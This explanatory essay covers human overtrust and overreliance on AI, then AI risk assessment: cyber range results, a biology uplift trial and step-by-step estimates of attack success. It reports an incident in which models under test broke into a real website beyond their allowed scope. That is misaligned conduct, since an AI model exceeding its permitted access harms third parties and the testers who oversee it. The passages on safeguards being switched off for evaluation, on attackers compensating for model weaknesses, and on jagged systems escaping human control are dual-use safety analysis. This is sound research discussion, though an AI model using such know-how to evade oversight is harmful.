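Algorithm appreciation means giving advice more weight when it comes from an algorithm than when it comes from a person. For example, a driver might doubt a passenger's estimate of the journey time but accept the same estimate from a phone, and may well be right to do so. Overtrust means believing a system is more reliable than it is, such as thinking that a chatbot counts the objects in a photograph correctly 95% of the time when it does so only 70% of the time.

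Overreliance is using a system's output when checking it, or doing the job oneself, would have led to a better result. A tired student who pastes a chatbot's references into an essay, knowing that it often invents them, relies on it too much without overtrusting it. Automation bias is failing to notice or correct a machine's error because one uses the machine's output in place of one's own checking. A bookkeeper who would spot a missing invoice when adding up accounts by hand may not look for one if the software shows no warning.

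### The same advice under two labels

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, ran six experiments on how people take advice. In most of them, participants made an estimate, received some advice and could then revise the estimate. The measure was the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If someone guesses that a man weighs 143 pounds, receives the advice "163" and settles on 153, they have given the advice a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice, and a weight of 1 means adopting it completely.

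In three of the experiments, the advice was an average of many people's estimates. Averaging is a simple algorithm, so the researchers could truthfully say that the same number came either from people or from an algorithm.

| What participants estimated | Participants | Weight if from an algorithm | Weight if from people |
|---|---|---|---|
| A man's weight, from a photograph | 202 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
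| Next chart positions of pop songs | 215 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| How much one stranger would like another as a date | 286 | 0.38 | 0.26 |

Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the outcome of the dating experiment. On average, the researchers wrongly expected participants to give more weight to the human advice.

People's preference for the algorithm weakened when the alternative was their own judgment. Using the airline task from the aversion research, Logg and colleagues asked 403 people whose estimate should determine their bonus. Among those choosing between the algorithm and another participant, 88% chose the algorithm, compared with 66% of those choosing between the algorithm and themselves. The two groups were about equally confident in the algorithm, but people thought more highly of their own estimates than of a stranger's. Some of what looks like distrust of machines may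 therefore be overconfidence in one's own judgment.

Experience in forecasting weakened algorithm appreciation further. The last experiment compared 301 members of the public with 70 American national security professionals, who forecast more often at work. Both groups estimated the man's weight and forecast three events, such as whether Britain would formally begin leaving the European Union before July 2017. Members of the public gave more weight to advice from an algorithm than to advice from people, while the professionals gave little weight to either. The two groups were about equally accurate when the advice came from people, but the professionals were less accurate than the public when it came from an algorithm.

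Ignoring the advice hurts accuracy only when the advice is good. For one of the three events, sanctions over a cyberattack, the advice put the chance at 12% and the event happened, so ignoring the advice would have helped. Three forecasts are also very few for judging anyone's accuracy.

People in these experiments favoured the algorithm's advice but still used it too little, so their appreciation didn't amount to overtrust. Logg and colleagues told another 671 people that their advice came either from one randomly chosen person or from an algorithm that combined 314 people's estimates. To be most accurate, participants should have given the single person's advice a weight of about 0.5 and the algorithm's a weight of about 1. The actual weights were 0.24 and 0.34.

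The experiments show that people presume machines are competent. Participants had no record of how well the algorithm judged body weight, pop songs or romantic attraction, yet they gave its advice extra weight on all three. This did no harm when the advice was good on every task. With an uneven system, people would also presume competence on tasks where the advice is bad.

### When people prefer AI

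Findings of appreciation and aversion conflict partly because the studies tested people at different points. Logg and colleagues gave participants no information about the algorithm's past performance, whereas the earlier experiments found aversion after participants had watched the model err. Logg and colleagues point out that participants in the aversion studies who had not seen the model err also chose it at least as often as they chose a human.

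Whether people prefer AI also depends on the task. Qin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *AI aversion or appreciation?*, combined 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. They propose that people prefer AI to humans only if AI seems more capable than people at the task and the task doesn't seem to call for personal treatment. According to MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others*, forecasting a product's sales meets both conditions. AI is at least as good as people at diagnosing skin cancer, but that task fails the second condition because patients want someone to consider their own case.

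The results are in Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. A positive d here means a preference for AI. The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* gives these averages after leaving out eight outliers:

| | Personal treatment seems unnecessary | Personal treatment seems necessary |
|---|---|---|
| AI seems more capable than people | 0.27 | −0.43 |
| AI does not seem more capable | −0.47 | −0.36 |

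Only the top left cell is positive, as the theory predicts, but results vary widely within each cell. Even in the top left cell, the supplement estimates that results from the middle 80% of comparable studies would range from −0.14 to 0.67, so some would show a preference for humans.

A panel of coders, not the original participants, rated how capable AI seemed in each context. The analysis therefore shows that people prefer AI for the kinds of task where the coders thought it capable, but not that any particular participant chose AI because they believed it was capable. The newest study in the analysis dates from 2022, so the results mostly concern formulas, robots and older assistants.

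In *Not all AI is created equal*, Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) analysed 440 results from 76,142 people and found a small average aversion to AI (d = −0.21). If ratings follow a bell curve, a random person rating AI would give a higher score than a random person rating the alternative about 44% of the time. Aversion was stronger in transport and public safety than in business. It was weaker in more realistic studies and in recent ones, where judgments of AI's competence in particular had become less negative.

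The two analyses disagree about robots. Qin and colleagues found more appreciation for physical robots than for algorithms without a body, while Zehnle and colleagues found that people responded most negatively to AI in a physical form. The average of such different studies evidently depends on which ones are included, so neither figure describes a fixed human attitude to AI.

Perceived capability matters in both accounts of when people accept AI, and *From Tools to Agents* (Li, Lai and Wang, 2025) identified it from 287 results as one of the main influences on acceptance. Uneven abilities distort that perception. In the framework of Qin and colleagues, people judge capability for a whole context, such as medical diagnosis or sales forecasting, but an uneven system can be excellent at one step in that context and poor at the next. Two managers might use the same system to report on a sales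 chart. One sees it explain the statistics very well and prefers it to an analyst, while the other sees it misread the height of a bar and prefers the analyst. Both follow the rule that Qin and colleagues describe, but the first overestimates the system's ability to read the chart and the second underestimates its ability to explain the statistics.

### Consultants outside the frontier

The experiment that named the "jagged technological frontier" tested what happens when skilled people use AI on a task it does badly. Dell'Acqua and colleagues ran it in 2023 with 758 consultants from Boston Consulting Group, and published it in a journal as *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2026). Some consultants worked without AI, some could use GPT-4, and some could use it after receiving videos and documents on how to use it well.

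About half of the consultants worked through 18 tasks in developing a new shoe, from proposing ideas to writing a press release. Pretests had shown that GPT-4 was good at such work. Consultants with AI completed 12% more of the tasks, worked about 25% faster and produced better answers.

The other participants had to recommend which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth. They received a spreadsheet that seemed complete and interview notes with details that changed how to interpret its figures. The researchers designed the case so that GPT-4 would reach the wrong conclusion from the files and instructions alone.

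| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe tasks: average quality (1 to 10) | 4.4 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| Brand case: correct recommendations | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60.0% |
| Brand case: average time | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Brand case: coherence of the argument (1 to 10) | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

The guidance seems to have made consultants more likely to get the brand case wrong, though the difference between the two AI groups could be due to chance (p = 0.08). Graders who didn't know the right answer rated wrong recommendations as more coherent when they were written with AI. A manager would have less reason to suspect such a recommendation, so one consultant's overreliance could mislead others.

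These figures don't show how often consultants run into such cases. In One Useful Thing's *Centaurs and Cyborgs*, Mollick, who worked on the study, recalls that the team struggled to find a task where the consultants would consistently beat the AI. They used GPT-4's blind spots to get an answer that was "wrong, but convincing". The evidence of harm therefore comes from a single task chosen to produce it. The evidence for the gains is stronger, since graders with experience in footwear design re-marked the shoe tasks and found even larger improvements. GPT-4 is long obsolete, and current models might well solve the brand case.

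### Telling right answers from wrong ones

The consultants had the evidence they needed to catch the error, but people often ask chatbots about things they can't check and have only the answer itself to go on. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) studied how well people judge answers in that situation.

A language model assigns a probability to each answer it could give. This probability is a fair guide to whether the answer is right, but users normally don't see it. In the experiments, 301 people read questions along with a model's answers and explanations, and estimated the chance that each answer was correct. The models were GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o.

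The researchers compared these estimates with the models' own probabilities in two ways. To measure calibration, they sorted answers into groups by stated confidence and calculated

calibration error = Σ (n / N) · |average confidence − share correct|

where n is the number of answers in a group and N is the total. Suppose someone gives 60 answers a 90% chance and 60% of them are right, and gives 40 answers a 60% chance and half of them are right. The error is 0.6 × 0.30 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.22. People's calibration error was much larger than the models' for all three models. On multiple-choice questions, this was mainly because people were too confident in the answers.

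The other comparison measured discrimination, which is how often a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one. Chance would give 50%. The models' probabilities scored 75% to 78%, while people reading the models' ordinary explanations scored 59% to 60%. The probabilities contained useful information about which answers were doubtful, but the explanations conveyed little of it.

Some of the overconfidence may come from how the researchers chose the questions. They included many that the models were unsure about, so the models got only 50% to 63% right. A participant with an accurate idea of how such models usually perform would have overestimated them here. The choice of questions doesn't explain the poor discrimination as easily, because people and models faced the same mixture of questions.

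The multiple-choice results also show how overtrust differs from overreliance. Participants gave their final answers after seeing the model's, and the two matched 82% of the time. When they disagreed with the model, participants were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. Participants trusted the model too much, but they knew too little about the subjects to do better by overruling it.

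### Long and confident explanations

In further experiments, Steyvers and colleagues varied the expressed confidence and length of the models' explanations. They instructed the models to write that they were sure, somewhat sure or not sure, regardless of the probability the models assigned to the answer. The length ranged from about nine words for a bare answer to a median of 64 to 115 words for longer explanations, depending on the model.

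People were more confident when the model sounded sure, which is reasonable if sure wording usually indicates a right answer. They were also more confident when the explanation was longer, but the extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. They ranked a right answer above a wrong one 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with no explanation, a difference small enough to be chance.

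Confident wording can mislead people because models also sound confident when they are wrong. Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* describes an experiment in which four language models predicted how well they would do at tasks such as trivia and a drawing game. The models tended to overestimate themselves, as people did. Current models rarely express doubt when they fail, as their wrong answers on Humanity's Last Exam showed.

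*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) attributes the lack of scepticism partly to fluency. It cites an experiment with 900 people in which GPT-4 was more persuasive than human debaters on political topics. But GPT-4 had personal information about the people it was debating, which may have mattered more than its fluency. Changing someone's political opinion is also different from getting them to accept a false answer. The experiment on explanation length is better evidence, because it changed only how the answers were presented.

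### Following a chatbot that is often wrong

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) tested how much people rely on AI for questions they could work out themselves. They used puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which the first answer that comes to mind is wrong. In the best-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

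In the first experiment, 359 people each solved seven puzzles, and two-thirds of them could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer on some randomly chosen puzzles and the tempting wrong answer on the others, always with a short explanation. Participants consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed its correct answers 93% of the time and its wrong answers 80% of the time.

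| | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| No chatbot available | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available and correct | 71.0% |
| Chatbot available and wrong | 31.5% |

This repeats the consultants' pattern with different people, a different model and a much shorter task. Shaw and Nave call it "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI system's answer with hardly any scrutiny. They consider it broader than automation bias, which concerns particular errors, because people stop reasoning about the problem altogether.

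The 80% figure probably overstates the chatbot's influence. Its wrong answers were mistakes people are prone to make anyway, and participants without a chatbot got more than half of the puzzles wrong, so many of those who "followed" a wrong answer would have given it unaided. The drop in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm. If the chatbot had been right half the time, participants with access to it would have solved about 51% of the puzzles, slightly more than those without it. Participants with the chatbot were also more confident, at 77% compared with 65%. Their confidence didn't fall significantly when more of the chatbot's answers were wrong, so they seem not to have noticed how unreliable it was.

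### Do impressive results cause overtrust?

Peaks, the tasks where AI far exceeds people, are one possible cause of overtrust. Someone who has seen a system prove a theorem might assume that it can also count, and so not check its answer. But people might also skip the check because the answer reads well, checking is a nuisance or they have no time.

A simple rule helps to separate these explanations. If checking always catches an error, it is worth doing when

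p · L > c

where p is the chance that the answer is wrong, L is the loss from missing an error and c is the cost of checking. If a check takes five minutes and a missed error wastes two hours, a user should check whenever p is above about 4%. An impressive result elsewhere could make users underestimate p for this task. A fluent explanation could make them underestimate p for this answer, whatever the system has done before. Both would be overtrust. Inconvenience and deadlines raise c, so they can reduce checking even if users know exactly how unreliable the system is.

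The experiment with consultants can't separate these causes. Dell'Acqua and colleagues varied who had access to AI, and that access gave consultants fluent text, a quicker way to finish and perhaps a high opinion of GPT-4 all at once. No consultant did both the shoe tasks and the brand case, so the study didn't test whether success on one led to carelessness on the other.

Shaw and Nave tested time pressure more directly in their second experiment, giving some of the 485 participants only 30 seconds per puzzle. These participants solved fewer puzzles than those with unlimited time, but they didn't consult the chatbot more often, and they followed its wrong answers about as often (72% versus 75%). People can therefore rely too much on a chatbot even without time pressure. Time pressure may still contribute outside the laboratory, because consulting a chatbot usually saves time at work, whereas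 in the experiment it used up some of the 30 seconds.

In the third experiment, which bears on convenience, Shaw and Nave paid some of 450 participants for each correct answer and told them after every puzzle whether they had been right. These participants still followed most of the chatbot's wrong answers, but they rejected 42% of them, compared with 20% among the others. A lack of effort therefore probably explains some of the overreliance. However, the feedback also showed people that the chatbot was unreliable, which would have raised their estimate of p. Because the same participants received both payment and feedback, the experiment can't separate their effects.

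Fluency has the clearest support as a cause of overtrust itself. Steyvers and colleagues randomly varied the length of explanations, so neither the model's track record nor the effort of checking can explain why people had more confidence in longer ones.

The evidence on peaks is less direct. In Dreyfuss and Raux's experiment, participants' confidence in ChatGPT rose more after it solved a hard problem than after it solved an easy one. The effort of checking answers can't explain this difference, because participants only had to estimate a probability. But they made their estimates about another hard problem, and the worry about peaks concerns easy problems.

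Mollick also recounts an experiment in which Dell'Acqua found that recruiters who used high-quality AI became careless. This shows that good performance on a task can make people less vigilant on that same task. Checking less is partly justified when a system is usually right at the task, but strong performance on a different task doesn't justify it.

Shaw and Nave found that people who trusted AI more were much more likely to follow its wrong answers. That trust may have come from impressive results, but the researchers did not ask participants about its source. Participants also filled in the trust questionnaire after solving the puzzles, so following the chatbot may have influenced how much they said they trusted it.

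To test whether seeing an AI system's peak abilities causes overtrust, researchers could show some participants a system solving a very hard problem and others the same system solving an ordinary one. Everyone would then receive the same wrong answer, worded identically, to an easy question, such as a miscount of coffee mugs. The researchers would ask how likely the answer is to be right, and vary how much effort it takes to check. If peaks cause overtrust, participants who saw the hard problem solved should rate the miscount as more likely to be right and check it less often, even when checking takes only a glance.

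## From what AI can do to how dangerous it is

A capability judgment is a belief about what a system can do, while a risk judgment is a belief about how likely it is to cause harm and how severe that harm would be. A system can be very capable and almost harmless, like a program that plays superb chess, or barely capable and deadly, like faulty software in a radiotherapy machine.

To judge how dangerous an AI system is, one needs to know not only what it can do but also what it is connected to, who uses it and why, which safeguards it has, and whether anyone would notice a problem in time. People who judge AI by one striking result tend to skip these questions. *On Jaggedness* (Coey, 2026) notes that some people evaluate AI by its best performances and others by its worst, which leads them to different outlooks. Coey writes that, in practice, what people emphasise is closely related to how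 capable they think AI is overall. A sceptic could still argue from the best performances, by saying that even what AI does best won't have much impact.

Three common arguments start from a striking result and end with a conclusion about danger.

### Too foolish to be dangerous

The dismissive argument runs as follows:

1. The system fails tasks that people find easy.
2. Whatever fails easy tasks also fails hard ones.
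3. Causing serious harm requires success at hard tasks.
4. So the system can't cause serious harm.

Current AI models can fail easy tasks and still succeed at hard ones. Some models that miss simple questions in Humanity's First Exam do research-level mathematics. People who expect a model that fails easy tasks to fail hard ones too are projecting human patterns of ability onto AI.

A system can also do serious harm by performing an easy task badly where the result matters, so the claim that serious harm requires hard tasks is too strong. The Michigan program that falsely accused people of fraud didn't need remarkable ability to do so.

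An AI system can't complete a harmful project if it reliably fails a necessary step and no person or other tool does that step for it. Miscounting coffee mugs in a picture, for example, is relevant only if the project depends on counting things in pictures. Anyone who argues that a system can't complete a project for this reason has to name the step, show that the system fails it even with good instructions and plenty of time, and check again when a new model comes out.

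### Clever enough to need no checking

Overtrust can rest on a similar argument in reverse:

1. The system passes tasks that people find hard.
2. Whatever passes hard tasks also passes easy ones.
3. A system that passes both needs little checking.
4. So this system needs little checking.

The mistake here is to infer that a model can do easy tasks because it can do hard ones. Yang and colleagues found that a model sometimes fails an easy question even after solving a harder one that contains it.

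The argument also leaves out how serious an error would be. An error rate of 1% may be fine for film recommendations, but a pharmacy with that error rate would need someone to check its prescriptions.

A good record justifies some trust, but only for the same kind of task under the same conditions, and only if somebody would have noticed the mistakes, because a system whose work nobody checks will seem to have a perfect record.

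### Superhuman in one dangerous field

The alarmed argument moves from one field to another:

1. The system is superhuman in one dangerous field, such as breaking into computers.
2. Whatever is superhuman in one dangerous field is close to superhuman in the others.
3. So the system is close to superhuman in every dangerous field, including the design of biological weapons.

An AI system with uneven abilities can be far better in one field than in another, so inferring its ability in one from its ability in the other requires separate evidence. Performance can be uneven even within a single field. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security-testing company Irregular, reports how an OpenAI model did on a test of finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware. The model solved 63% of the challenges Irregular classed as easy, 30% of the medium ones, 39% of the hard ones and none of the "elite"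 ones. Someone who saw only the easy results would think the model much better at hacking than someone who saw only the elite results.

Ability in one dangerous field can be enough to justify alarm. A system that could shut down power grids would be a serious threat even if it knew no biology. Improvement in one field is also some evidence of improvement in others, because benchmark scores tend to rise together. A sudden improvement in hacking is therefore a good reason to test the same model's biology skills soon, though it can't replace the test.

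### Which part of the profile matters for which harm

A system's strongest abilities matter most for misuse. Someone who wants to misuse it chooses which tasks to give it, throws away the bad answers and does the remaining work alone or with other tools. The system's weaknesses therefore protect potential victims only where the attacker can't make up for them.

Valleys matter most for accidents, which happen when someone gives a system a task it does badly and nobody catches the error. Peaks can make accidents worse because they encourage people to hand over more work and can increase the damage a mistake does. CyberScoop, a news site, describes a July 2026 incident in which Irregular was testing how well OpenAI's models could hack. A human configuration error gave the models access to the public internet, where they mistook a real site for part of the test and broke into it. The models'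 mistake did harm only because they were good at breaking in.

When an AI system carries out a long project without human help, the weakest necessary step matters most. The system has to complete every step, so its chance of finishing can't be higher than its chance of completing the step it does worst.

### A project with ten steps

If a project has n steps, and the system must succeed at each one in turn, its chance of completing the project is

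P = p₁ · p₂ · … · pₙ

where each p is the chance of success at a step, given that the earlier steps have succeeded. The table applies this to a project with ten steps.

| Situation | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| All ten steps at 0.9 | 35% |
| Nine steps at 0.9 and one at 0.2 | 8% |
| The same, but a person does the weak step | 39% |
| The same without the person, in ten free and independent attempts | 55% |

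Making one step much harder lowers the average success rate per step only from 0.90 to 0.83, but it cuts the chance of finishing by more than three-quarters. A high average benchmark score can therefore hide a low chance of finishing the whole task. Perfecting one of the nine strong steps would raise the chance of finishing only from 7.7% to 8.6%, whereas perfecting the weak step would raise it to 39%.

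When a person can do the step that a model does badly, the effect is the same as if the model did that step perfectly. A model that is nearly useless for an attack it carries out without human help can therefore be quite useful to an attacker with the right skill.

Repeated attempts can also make up for a weak step. If each attempt has a 7.7% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 1 − (1 − 0.077)¹⁰, or about 55%. This figure assumes that the attacker can make all ten attempts without penalty and that they fail independently of one another, which often isn't true. If each failure has a 30% chance of alerting a defender who stops the attack, the chance of success within ten attempts falls to about 22%.

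Whether attempts are independent matters just as much. Suppose the weak step is impossible on four targets out of five and certain to work on the fifth. A single attempt on a random target still succeeds about 8% of the time, but ten attempts on the same target succeed only about 20% of the time, because retrying doesn't help on most targets. Attackers who don't care whom they hit can try ten different targets instead, which brings the chance of at least one success back to 55%.

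Real tests show a similar gap between doing most of a project and finishing it. In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published results from a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Claude Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average but finished the whole attack in only 3 of 10 attempts. If the steps were equally hard and independent, finishing even 3 in 10 attempts would require a success rate of about 96% on each step.

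### Twelve out of twelve

The network in the April test was small and weakly defended. AISI then spent five months building a harder one, called Zero Energy, which simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. A security firm helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. AISI did not plant a weakness for the models to find.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that these two OpenAI models broke into the network without human help in every completed run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished. AISI's chief executive, Henry de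 Zoete, said that the institute had expected the range to remain unsolved for much longer.

Twelve successes in a row would be unlikely if the true success rate were below about 78%. Each necessary step must succeed at least as often as the whole attempt, so probably no step on this network regularly stopped GPT-6.2 Astra, at least when it had time to retry.

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists several ways the test conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking. The network had automated protection but no security team to respond to an attack, and one of Windows's built-in defences was off for technical reasons. A setup error also let the models reach protected parts of the network without first breaking into the outer machines.

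Two of these conditions correspond to changes in the ten-step example. The setup error let the models skip an early part of the attack, and the absence of a security team meant that failed attempts had little consequence. The perfect record is therefore not an estimate of how the models would do against a well-staffed company. But Zero Energy also lacked real users and the old equipment that accumulates in most organisations, both of which often give attackers a way in. AISI also thinks that better supporting software, a bigger budget or a human guide could improve the models' results.

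The result matters for risk because it concerns a complete attack. OpenAI sets safety thresholds separately for each field. It rates a model's hacking ability "Critical" if the model can, for example, plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. Excelling at one part of an attack would not be enough. According to Constantin, AISI said its results support OpenAI's view that both models meet the "Critical" standard.

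### Novices in a laboratory

Success at hacking doesn't measure how much AI helps with biology, where part of the work is physical. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, note that leading models already outperformed experts on written tests of laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting. They asked whether such models would help beginners do the laboratory work.

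The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Everyone could use the internet, but only a randomly chosen half could use AI. That half had the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The researchers mainly wanted to know how many people would complete the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

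Of the 77 participants with AI, 4 completed all three (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). AI may have helped with some of the work, such as growing cells, where 69% of participants with AI succeeded, compared with 55% of those without it, although this difference could be chance (p = 0.059). Those with AI also tended to get further into each task before giving up or running out of time. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimate that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range runs from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

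Experts had expected a much larger effect. In a companion survey, specialists and people with strong forecasting records predicted that 12% would finish without AI and 27% with it. During the study, participants who used AI came to think it had helped them less, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model.

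In the ten-step example, a person can make up for the system's weak step only if they can do that step themselves. Novices can't easily supply the manual skill and trained observation that the models lacked. They also couldn't always tell when the models were wrong, which happened often when participants asked which DNA fragments and materials to use. An experienced biologist would catch more of these errors and might benefit more from the models. A peak in AI ability therefore adds more to the danger of misuse when it supplies what the attacker is missing.

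The trial can't rule out that AI helped, because so few people finished that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Hong and colleagues also warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate, since newer models and more practised users could do better. But the trial left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which would be further obstacles for a real attacker.

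These two tests differ too much to show that AI is dangerous in computing and safe in biology. The models in the laboratory trial were more than a year older than those that broke into Zero Energy, and they advised beginners, while the newer models worked alone. The break-ins are no evidence that a model can guide a beginner through laboratory work, and the beginners' failures in 2025 don't show that a model from late 2026 wouldn't help them.

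### Whether unevenness adds to the danger

Morris and colleagues, who proposed the jaggedness index, give one reason uneven abilities might make AI more dangerous and another reason they might make it safer.

They call the danger the "Golem Problem", after the clay giant of Jewish legend that carries out orders without understanding them. A system might be superhuman at coding or scientific reasoning but have little common sense or awareness of context, so it could pursue a narrow goal without anticipating the consequences. The models that broke into a real site during a test behaved rather like this.

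A very uneven system may be reassuring because it may be a specialist, unable to carry out a complicated plan that crosses several fields. It would still need people to fill the gaps, and those people could supervise it. Morris and colleagues say such a system is arguably less likely to escape human control than one with more even abilities. They offer no measurements for either claim and call for research on how jaggedness relates to real risks.

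The two claims don't conflict, because the Golem Problem is about accidents, while the need for human help limits what an AI can do on its own. Neither is very reassuring about misuse, since a human attacker will willingly supply the abilities the AI lacks. The need for human help also protects us only to the extent that the helpers understand what they are doing. Someone who solves one small problem for an AI agent may not know the rest of the plan.

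We can't tell from the jaggedness index alone which effect will dominate. A system that is superb at hacking and hopeless at cooking could have the same index as one with those abilities reversed. To judge the danger, we need to know which abilities are high and which are low.

Morris and colleagues also argue that danger can grow as the floor rises. Planning a biological attack takes reasoning, coding and specialist knowledge together, so a higher and more even floor may be a sign that a model can carry out complex plans. In the ten-step example, improving the weak step from 0.2 to 0.9 raises the chance of finishing from 8% to 35%. A model can therefore become more dangerous as its abilities become more even, even if its best results stay the same, and people who watch only for spectacular achievements could miss the change.

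A peak in software engineering could raise the other abilities as well. Much of AI research is programming, and Morris and colleagues suggest that systems with this peak could speed up the research even if people still have to supply the ideas. This gives the alarmed argument some of the support it otherwise lacks, but it is a prediction about later systems and doesn't make the present one any better at biology.

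### The bottleneck view

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor look for weaknesses in the steps between AI's abilities and its dangers that lie outside the AI system itself. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that AI will change society much as earlier general-purpose technologies did. They call this the median outcome, not a certainty. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* restates the central idea that a long causal chain connects increases in AI's abilities to effects on society, and that both benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI.

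Several steps in that chain are slow. Companies have to build products, reorganise their work and satisfy regulators. Some systems also have to learn from failures in the real world. In a published conversation with Narayanan, *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, the researcher Ajeya Cotra illustrates this part of the argument with self-driving cars and agents that book travel. Developers have to wait for data from real use, and people may not want a company to test an unfinished product on them.

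People who hold the strongest form of this view accept that AI can be brilliant. Suppose a new drug takes ten years to reach patients, and designing the molecule takes one of those years. An AI system that designs the molecule instantly reduces the wait to nine years, and no further improvement in its designs will shorten it. Evidence that the slow steps are getting faster, or that people can skip them, would therefore count against the bottleneck view, but an AI system's proof of a famous theorem would not.

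The bottleneck view also gives people a reason to ask how much human work went into an impressive result. In May 2026 Google announced that a team of AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900. Kapoor and Narayanan examined the claim with three colleagues in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*. The "single prompt" had grown to many thousands of lines. Google did not say how many attempts it had taken to write the prompt or exactly what it counted as human intervention, and it did not release the code for others to check. The agents may well have done most of the work, and the five researchers accept that agents can now make progress on some tasks for very long periods. But outsiders couldn't tell whether people had done the steps the agents were weak at.

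The argument about slow adoption is strongest for jobs and economic growth. It also applies to some extent to accidents, since a system can't do much damage in hospitals that haven't started using it. It is much weaker for misuse, as Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge, because an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt anything. For misuse, they argue instead that the danger depends on whether a new ability helps attackers more than defenders, and on how well society can withstand attacks.

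The journalist Derek Thompson accepts Kapoor and Narayanan's account of the labour market but thinks that AI's risks are abnormal, because dangerous abilities can emerge that even the developers did not foresee. He thinks this justifies extraordinary measures, such as government limits on what companies may release. The two researchers reply that such limits would have serious drawbacks and would not last. Nuclear weapons require enriched uranium, which is hard to get, but AI has no comparable physical bottleneck, and rival states can match the leading systems within months. Kapoor and Narayanan would rather spread defences throughout society than depend on a single barrier.

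This plan is difficult to carry out because bottlenecks also slow defenders, most of which are organisations. A hospital may need weeks to test and install a security update, while an attacker can use a new model on the day it becomes available. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that governments have been reluctant to invest in this kind of resilience. They see some value in testing models before release, which could give defenders more time to prepare.

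## How the public judges AI risk

Few people work through the steps of a cyberattack or a drug trial before deciding how much AI worries them. Psychologists call people's own judgments of how likely and how serious a harm is "risk perception", to distinguish them from statistical or engineering estimates. These judgments depend on feelings, news and trust as well as on beliefs about what a technology can do.

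### Dread, unfamiliarity and liking

In the 1970s and 1980s, the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues had people rate dozens of hazards, from bicycles to nuclear power, on many characteristics. Two dimensions, dread and unfamiliarity, captured most of the differences. People dread a hazard more when it seems uncontrollable, potentially catastrophic and unfair in whom it harms. A hazard is more unfamiliar when it is new, hard to observe and poorly understood, or when its effects are delayed. Nuclear power scored high on both dimensions and bicycles low. The more people dreaded a hazard, the more strictly they wanted the government to regulate it.

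Slovic also noticed that a small accident can change opinion a great deal if people take it as a sign of worse to come. A train crash can kill many people without much changing what the public thinks of trains. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant killed nobody at the time but did lasting damage to the American nuclear industry.

Slovic's other explanation is the affect heuristic, by which people judge a technology's risks partly by whether they like it. In an experiment published in 2000, Melissa Finucane, Slovic and colleagues gave people information about either the risks or the benefits of a technology such as nuclear power. People who read that the benefits were high tended to rate the risks lower, even though they had learned nothing new about them.

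These accounts and competence inference make different predictions about a technology that is brilliant and clumsy by turns.

| | Perceived risk after a foolish error | Perceived risk after a brilliant feat |
|---|---|---|
| Competence inference | Falls, because AI seems too weak to do much harm | Rises, because AI seems powerful |
| Dread and unfamiliarity | Rises, if the error suggests that nobody understands or controls AI | Rises, if the feat makes a catastrophe easier to imagine |
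| Affect heuristic | Rises, if the error makes people dislike AI | Falls, if the feat makes people like AI |

Seeing an AI miscount mugs leads people to conclude that AI is harmless only if they judge its risk by how competent it seems. If dread and unfamiliarity matter most, uneven abilities are about the worst kind for public confidence, because both the feats and the blunders add to the worry.

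### Seeing different parts of the profile

People also differ in which AI successes and failures they see. Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, published in September 2026, contrasts a mid-career manager with an employee of Anthropic. The manager has little time to experiment, uses AI mostly as a search engine and for polishing emails, and doesn't understand the hype. The employee watches rapidly improving models all day and finds them mesmerising and sometimes frightening. Laboratories use new models weeks before their public release and have early training data on later models months before release, so their warnings often concern progress that outsiders can't check.

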